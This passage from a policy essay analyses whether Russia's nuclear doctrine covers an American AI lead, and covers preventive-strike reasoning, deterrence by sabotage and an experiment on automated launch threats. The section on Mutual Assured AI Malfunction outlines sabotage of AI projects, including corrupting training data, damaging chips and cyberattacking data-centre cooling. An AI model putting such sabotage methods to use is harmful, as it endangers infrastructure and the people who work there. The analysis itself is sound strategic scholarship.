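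A wider definition of aggression would not be enough to create a ground for nuclear use, because 19d requires the aggression to involve conventional weapons, however serious the threat to sovereignty. Paragraphs 10 and 11 also apply only to aggression, so under the present definition Russia could not use them to name an attacker. A Russian government could therefore lose power through foreign pressure without the doctrine allowing it to use nuclear weapons.

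### The broad reading

A Russian official who wanted the doctrine to cover an American lead in AI could point out that paragraph 15 lists only the "main" dangers, that paragraph 8 allows Russia to adjust the text, that uncertainty is one of the principles of deterrence, and that the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The official could conclude that no foreign government should assume an AI lead falls outside the policy.

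The doctrine lists only the "main" dangers, so Moscow can add an AI lead to them. It cannot add one to the grounds for nuclear use in the same way, because paragraph 19 has no such word. The Russian Foreign Ministry's English version lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, which could leave room for others. But the Russian word is *opredelyayushchimi*, which the Russia Maritime Studies Institute more accurately translates as "determining". The list is not explicitly exhaustive, but it would be strange to leave out some of the conditions that determine whether Russia may use nuclear weapons.

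Paragraph 8 shows that Russia can change the policy, but it does not show that any such change is already part of it. The Russian verb there, *utochnyat'sya*, suggests making a text more precise, so "adjusted" is a closer translation than the institute's "amended". If unlisted grounds already counted, Russia would have had little reason to add 19e in 2024.

The principle of uncertainty does not help the official either, since it leaves out the conditions for nuclear use.

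The argument from the president's power is the best of the four. Russian law puts more checks on a declaration of martial law than the Fundamentals put on a nuclear strike. Under the Federal Constitutional Law on Martial Law, the president must state the circumstances that justify his decree and publish it immediately. The Federation Council normally has 48 hours to vote on it, and if it refuses, the decree lapses the next day. Paragraph 20 of the Fundamentals says only that the president decides. A vote would be impractical with missiles on the way, but the Fundamentals do not require one even when there is more time.

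A president who ordered a strike over an American AI model would therefore not need anyone else to agree that one of the doctrine's grounds for nuclear use had been met. Nothing in the text would prevent the strike, though that does not mean the text permits it.

### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the doctrine protects Russia's sovereignty only against aggression with conventional weapons, so an unused AI lead is irrelevant. Paragraphs 18 and 19d both require such aggression, which supports this reading. According to a commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council, the phrase "critical threat" probably explains the older one about a threat to the state's very existence. If so, a threat would have to be nearly as grave as before 2024 to count, and falling behind in a technology would not be enough.

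The narrow reading is right about 19d, though the Fundamentals do not define conventional weapons. Russia's 2014 military doctrine, in its description of modern warfare, lists electronic warfare and information and control systems alongside missiles and drones. Moscow could therefore argue that a cyber attack that wrecked power stations used conventional weapons, but it could not argue this about an AI model that had not been used in any attack.

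A bigger problem is that 19d is only one of five grounds. An official in Washington who relied on it alone might conclude that Russia could claim a right to use nuclear weapons only after suffering a serious conventional attack. That would overlook 19c, which requires neither aggression nor a weapon, and 19e, which does not require a critical threat.

The network intrusion and the drone raid come closest to a ground for nuclear use, because in both cases someone has acted against Russia and there is a ground that avoids the demanding test in 19d. The raid comes closer of the two, because it is easier to establish that drones crossed a border than to establish the purpose of hidden code. In the laboratory, missile defence, tracking and data centre cases, the United States can do more than before but has not yet acted against Russia. The pressure campaign is an action against Russia, but it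 involves no weapons and does not affect Russia's nuclear forces.

### What amendment would cover the laboratory

Small changes to the text would not make the laboratory's model a ground for using nuclear weapons. If Russia deleted the words about conventional weapons from paragraphs 18 and 19d, a destructive cyber attack could qualify more easily, but training a model would still not be aggression. If Russia also extended "aggression" to economic and informational pressure, the campaign in case 7 could qualify, but the laboratory's model still would not, because the laboratory has put no pressure on anyone.

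Adding advanced AI to paragraph 15 would classify it as a danger. To make it a ground for nuclear use, Russia would need to add a condition to paragraph 19 that is met when an adversary acquires a capability, whether or not the adversary acts. A hypothetical 19f might read: "receipt of reliable data that an adversary has acquired means capable of preventing response actions by nuclear forces". Russia would probably also have to change paragraph 18, which ties the right to use nuclear weapons to an attack.

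That would allow preventive nuclear use, which even Medvedev concedes the Fundamentals do not directly provide for. It would also apply to much more than AI models, since a very good missile defence or a system that tracked every launcher and submarine could meet the same condition. And Russia would have difficulty obtaining the "reliable data". Radar can detect a missile launch, but an intelligence service cannot easily establish from outside what a model could do to Russia's nuclear forces, and the Americans themselves might not know until they tried.

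Changing the doctrine again would be procedurally simple, since Putin replaced the 2020 text by decree. Some warning might appear in Russian military writing. The French research institute Ifri (2025) finds that Russian military theorists argued for extending nuclear deterrence between 1993 and 2003, and that official doctrine later reflected their arguments. Articles in today's Russian military journals describe AI as a danger to deterrence, but one proposing that Russia use nuclear weapons to prevent an American lead in AI would be new.

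### Results under the current text

| Case | Listed danger? | Aggression? | Ground for use met? | Who counts as the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger model in a laboratory | No | No | No | Nobody |
| 2. AI-improved missile defence | Yes (15b, and 15d if in space) | No | No | Nobody |
| 3. Tracking mobile missiles in peacetime | No, but Moscow could add it | No | No, unless someone tampers with the launchers | Nobody |
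| 4. Intrusion into nuclear command | Not in the Fundamentals; a military risk in the 2014 doctrine | Doubtful | Arguably (19c), if the intruder altered the network | The state behind it, if Russia can identify one |
| 5. Drone raid on a bomber base | Yes (15b) | Yes, unless in self-defence | Yes (19e), if the launch is "massive"; possibly 19c | The neighbour and the United States (11) |
| 6. Data centres in an allied country | Possibly (15c), if next to Russia or its allies | No, unless used in an attack | No | Nobody yet; the host is a target of deterrence if it helps prepare aggression (9) |
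| 7. Economic pressure and propaganda | Mostly not; 15g if it isolates territory | No | No | Nobody |

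## Whether Russia could credibly threaten nuclear use over an AI lead

The 2024 doctrine gives Russia no grounds for using nuclear weapons against a country merely for having better AI. But Putin could change the doctrine by decree, or threaten nuclear use anyway, and Washington would then have to judge whether he meant it.

A threat is *credible* if its target believes there is a real chance the other side will carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give two reasons why nuclear threats against another nuclear power usually lack credibility. The target can retaliate with its own weapons, so carrying out the threat would be irrational, and there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons at all. Both reasons are weaker if a government thinks it is about to lose everything anyway. Anyone who expects Russia to make a credible nuclear threat over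 AI therefore has to explain why an American lead would make the Russian government think this.

### The preventive argument

The usual explanation has four premises:

1. The rival's AI lead will end Russia's second-strike capability.
2. Russia will see this in time.
3. Waiting is worse than acting.
4. A nuclear threat would stop the project.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a version of this argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every cognitive task. If such a system could break nuclear deterrence, they reason, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence. They might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack "preemptive", though by the usual definition it would be preventive. They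 oppose an American race to superintelligence, but they adopt its supporters' assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, without defending that assumption.

It is doubtful that an AI lead would end Russia's second-strike capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could cancel those deterrents as well. Only a monopoly would end Russia's second-strike capability, and one undetected submarine might be enough to preserve it. *Against racing to AGI* likewise questions whether the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers. Subnuclear dominance would still frighten Moscow, but Russia could respond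 as it now does to NATO's conventional strength, by threatening nuclear retaliation if attacked.

Putin also made it harder for Russia to argue from the first premise when he said in November 2026 that having the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority.

The premise that an AI lead would be decisive conflicts with the premise that Russia would detect it in time to make a threat. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power very rapidly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a faster increase would give foreign intelligence services less time to notice it. They answer that states might recognise early on where a project was heading. Moscow would then be acting on a forecast, and many projects that never produced a decisive weapon would look similar early on. If Russia threatened all of them, it would be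 making nuclear threats almost continuously.

The third premise depends heavily on what Russia's leaders believe. Suppose they saw a 20% chance that an American project would end in dominance over Russia, and considered this half as bad as a full American nuclear attack. The expected harm from waiting would then be one tenth of that from such an attack (0.2 × 0.5). A Russian nuclear strike that was certain to stop the project would be the better choice only if the chance of full American retaliation were below 10%. If the strike had only an even chance of succeeding, the chance of retaliation would have to be below about 5%. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to see how Moscow could be that confident of avoiding full retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States. But a leader who was certain of American dominance and thought it as bad as annihilation would accept almost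 any risk.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that the attack might be small, and mention cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even tactical nuclear weapons. They note that Russian military planners have recently suggested limited nuclear strikes. A rival might hope that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear war. However, the most important American data centres are in the United States. Russia has so far not used even one nuclear weapon against Ukraine, which has none, and a strike on American soil would be far more dangerous.

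Governments have considered preventive nuclear war before. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that sensible people can find the idea attractive. But Washington attacked neither country, even though a nuclear weapons programme is easier to recognise than a dangerous AI model and both rivals were much weaker then than the United States is now.

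Waiting also gives Russia time to make an American monopoly less likely without starting a war, through countermeasures such as more warheads and dispersed launchers.

The last premise is that a threat would make the United States stop. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, explain why it is generally harder to compel a state to change its behaviour than to deter it from doing something new. Complying means visibly giving in, people tend to fight harder to keep what they have, and a concession can leave the country weaker against the next demand. A president who closed America's leading AI laboratories because Putin demanded it would face all three problems, and the risk that China would take the lead.

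Russia would then have to check that the work had stopped. The companies that build the most capable models also sell them to ordinary customers, so they could not switch off every data centre. If Moscow suspected that a secret project was continuing, it would have to repeat the threat or drop it.

Russia would also have trouble timing the threat. Early in an American AI project, it would have plenty of working missiles but little evidence that the AI was dangerous. Later the evidence might be better, but if the AI was about to neutralise Russia's missiles, the Americans would have less reason to fear them. There may be a period in between when both the evidence and the missiles are good enough, but Moscow could not know in advance when it would come or how long it would last.

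### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power will accept a large disadvantage in AI. A rival with a vastly more powerful system could use it to threaten every other state's survival, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect other states to sabotage a threatening AI project before it succeeds, and a government that expects this has little reason to try for a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

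They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
- Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt the training data, damage the model or make its chips fail more often.
- The rival openly attacks data centres or nearby power plants by cyber means.
- It bombs them.
- It widens the conflict by attacking many data centres or threatening targets unrelated to AI.

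Hendrycks and his co-authors do not include nuclear use in their proposed escalation ladder, and they think even bombing data centers would probably be unnecessary. But they say that under dire circumstances states might climb "existing escalation ladders", which between nuclear powers could end in nuclear use.

They expect sabotage to work partly because data centres are exposed. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

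If Russia can ruin a training run with malicious code or destroy the data center with a conventional missile, it has even less need of a nuclear threat. It would also find it hard to present nuclear use as its last resort.

Sabotage could still escalate. Under mutual assured destruction, both sides hold back because they expect catastrophic punishment for an unmistakable attack. A sabotaged AI company, by contrast, would survive, and its government could retaliate. If Russian hackers shut down the cooling at a data centre in Texas and the resulting fire killed several engineers, Washington might respond against Russia's power grid. A conventional missile would be riskier, because American officers watching it approach could not rule out a nuclear warhead. Katzke and Futerman add that a non-nuclear attack might be more likely because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. Sabotage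 could then lead to a war that neither government would have started with missiles.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want the major powers to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes one measure for another, and to build data centres far from cities. Both proposals are sensible, but they require cooperation or foresight, and Russia and the United States have not even replaced New START.

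It is also hard to tell when a project has become threatening enough to attack. AI capability increases by degrees, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether its computers are training a military system or answering customers' questions. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI deterrence, which have unclear requirements and no purely technical solution. It proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a facility without revealing its secrets, but calls such systems speculative.

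Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which is one of the conditions under which verification has worked. That might be true of a single state project in a desert compound, but it is less convincing for companies that train their most powerful models and their commercial products on the same computers.

Secret sabotage would make observation harder. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. The victim may also blame a foreign power for an ordinary software fault, and the saboteur may not know whether its attack worked.

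### China and Russia in these arguments

Most of this literature is about China. *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses how Beijing would respond to a hypothetical American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* discusses a race between the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman name both Russia and China as states that might attack, but they describe the main danger as war with China, which they think may be able to compete in building superintelligence.

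Not all of these arguments apply to Russia. MAIM is mutual because each side has an AI project that the other can damage. Russia has much less AI development to lose, so Washington could not deter Russian sabotage by threatening Russian data centres alone. It would have to threaten something else, which would widen the conflict sooner.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a rival may hold back from attacking if it believes it can win the race itself. China might believe this but Russia hardly could, so by their reasoning Russia has more cause to interfere than China does. But Russia could also leave the problem to China, since an American monopoly requires the United States to outpace both.

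Russia also has far more nuclear warheads than China, which has roughly 600, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An American AI system would probably have to be more capable to disarm Russia than to disarm China, so Russia has less reason to expect to suddenly lose its deterrent. But Russia depends more on that deterrent, because its economy is much smaller than China's and it has fewer other ways to compete with the United States.

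### Karaganov's proposal

In 2026 Sergei Karaganov proposed a change to Russia's doctrine that sounds close to a threat against technological superiority. He is the academic supervisor of the world economics and politics faculty at the Higher School of Economics and a leading figure in the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy, but he does not speak for the government.

The version of Karaganov's proposal that drew attention abroad came from press reports. Dagens' *Russia escalates nuclear rhetoric with terrifying new proposal*, citing the newspaper Express, quoted him as saying that Russia must be obliged to use nuclear weapons if countries with greater "demographic, economic and scientific-technical potential" waged war on it. The condition is war, but a reader who noticed only the words "scientific-technical potential" might conclude that Karaganov wanted to answer a technological lead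 with nuclear weapons.

His own text is more cautious. He wrote *How Russia can win the new world war* (2026) for the Russian magazine Profile, and the broadcaster RT published it in English on 4 May. In it, he wanted the doctrine to cover aggression by a coalition with greater economic, demographic and technological potential. He wrote that nuclear use "may become unavoidable" in that case, as a real last resort, but that Russia should first use conventional weapons against command centres and strategic infrastructure. Two weeks later, he was blunter in an interview with Vesti, saying that Russia should be obliged, not merely entitled, to use nuclear weapons. There he mentioned only economic and demographic potential, leaving out technological potential. He also wanted Russia to move nuclear munitions forward and deploy shorter-range missiles, at least in Europe.

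In every version, a war against Russia triggers the rule, and superiority only determines which enemies the rule covers. NATO already has far more people and a far larger economy than Russia, so it would qualify whether or not it led in AI. An AI laboratory in a country at peace with Russia would not trigger the rule, however good its models were.

Karaganov's proposal would nonetheless lower the nuclear threshold considerably, because the obligation he described to Vesti does not depend on a critical threat to sovereignty or territory. He also writes in the Profile article that a full-scale world war has already begun and that the West is Russia's main adversary in it. If the government adopted both his rule and his view of the war, it would already be obliged to use nuclear weapons, and each day it did not use them would be evidence that the obligation meant nothing.

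Writing "obliged" into a decree would not bind the president much, because he could ignore or amend the decree. Medvedev has claimed that the current doctrine already contains such an obligation, but Putin has not acted on it.

Karaganov's other remarks are just as equivocal. According to Life.ru, he told the Telegram channel Yunashev Live on 1 October 2026 that it was "never too late" for a preventive nuclear strike, though he would like to avoid one. The next day, in an interview for Vesti, he said that a nuclear war could have winners, but that even a victorious strike would be a sin and leave a heavy moral scar on the Russian people. A foreign government could read these statements as a threat or as an explanation of why Russia would not carry out such a strike.

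Sergei Karaganov has provoked opposition inside Russia too. According to a reply in the journal Russia in Global Affairs to his earlier article "A Difficult but Necessary Decision", the superpowers had built their relations on the belief that any nuclear use would lead to all-out war. Fear of that outcome, in this account, deterred the adversary and restrained "the hotheads at home".

### The experiment on automated threats

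A leader can try to make an irrational threat believable by giving up the power to withdraw it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could do something similar by handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer, which would not take the consequences into account unless programmed to.

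One survey describes a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, a human controls the launch. In the other, Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his troops this way, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack.

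In the first two studies, members of the British public each saw one version. The third study used members of parliament (MPs), and because so few took part, each saw both versions in random order.

| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people less willing to defy Putin? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes: 20% strongly opposed defying him, against 10.9% without automation |
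| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not significantly, though the difference went the same way |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No: about 39% in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The second study is a fairer test than the first because Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The effect on credibility remained after this change, but the effect on people's willingness to back down became too uncertain to count as a finding.

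The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. Automation made them more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would help them justify a retreat to voters. Their War on the Rocks article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the public found the threats more credible. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again*, limited the advantage to certain circumstances.

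The first public sample also thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with automation. That risk might make a target more cautious, but it would also worry any Russian leader considering an automated system. Even so, 42% to 47% of that sample supported defying Putin.

The scenario gives Russia several advantages it might not have in reality. Intelligence agencies confirm that the automatic system is on, whereas a real government would have to work out whether Putin was lying. Respondents also risked nothing by answering as they did, and all of them were British, while people in Washington with far better military advice would make the most important decisions about an American AI project.

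A more basic difficulty is that no sensor can detect that an American laboratory has trained a model capable of ending Russia's nuclear deterrent. The imaginary computer monitors missiles and aircraft, which sensors can pick up, so it can detect when NATO has crossed the line. For an AI model, Russia would need people to collect intelligence, interpret it and inform the computer that the condition had been met. Those people could hesitate or change their minds, so the threat would no longer be automatic, which is what made it frightening.

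Automation would be better suited to a threat to retaliate for an actual attack on Russia's command network than to a threat over an AI lead. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation could increase the credibility of threats to respond to a major cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they did not test this.

### What Russia would gain from a vague threat

Russia could avoid some of these difficulties by never saying exactly what it would do. Karaganov gave an example on 1 October 2026, when he told Vesti that Putin and the foreign minister had repeatedly warned that a war in Europe would be very short. He added that they had not said this meant massive use of nuclear weapons, but that they had it in mind. If he was right, they had made a nuclear threat that they could deny, and nobody could later say they had failed to carry it out.

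Moscow would risk little by making a similar hint about AI. An official might say that Russia would regard any attempt to use AI to upset strategic stability as a grave danger and would respond with all necessary means. The phrase "all necessary means" could cover sanctions, sabotage, new missiles or nuclear weapons, and it would leave Russia free to do nothing. The statement might also encourage American politicians who already wanted to slow AI development.

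But hinting at nuclear use also achieves less. Schwartz and Horowitz included a third version of their scenario with a more implicit nuclear threat, and respondents found it less credible and less effective than the explicit ones. Western audiences may now be particularly hard to frighten. In September 2026 Kommersant published Western experts' explanations of why their countries did not fear Russian nuclear weapons, and Karaganov complains that European leaders only pretend to fear them.

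An explicit threat works better when it protects something definite. Vedomosti reported that, on the same day as his remarks about a short war, Karaganov welcomed statements that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked Kaliningrad, calling them "sobering". Both sides would know if NATO attacked Kaliningrad. Russia would also be defending its own territory, which makes a nuclear response easier to believe.

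To make an equally definite threat over AI, Moscow would have to name a line, such as a certain amount of computing power or a model that could find mobile missile launchers. American companies might cross the computing limit within months, without knowing or caring. Russia would then have to attack a nuclear power over an AI model or reveal that it had been bluffing, as it did when Ukraine fired American missiles into Russia in 2024. If the line were the ability to find launchers, Russia might not know when someone had crossed it.

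By making such a threat, Moscow would also reveal to Washington what it feared. If Russia announced that a certain AI system could make Russian missiles useless, American planners would learn where to invest, and some of them might become more confident that a first strike could work. China is also building advanced AI and would be unlikely to welcome a rule that made such work a reason for nuclear attack.

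Russia can more credibly threaten to respond to a specific use of AI than to an AI lead itself. For example, it could warn that it would treat tampering with its launch network as the start of a nuclear attack. That warning would concern a hostile act against its own forces, and Moscow could make it without admitting that it had fallen behind. The Americans would still doubt that Russia would start a nuclear war over a cyberattack, but they would have more reason to be careful around that network.

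Russian leaders might also fear an American lead without threatening anyone over it. If they expected the United States to disarm them, a public warning would reveal their vulnerability and give Washington time to protect the American AI project. Russian leaders might prefer to sabotage the project quietly or put their missiles on higher alert, so their silence about AI is weak evidence that they are unconcerned.
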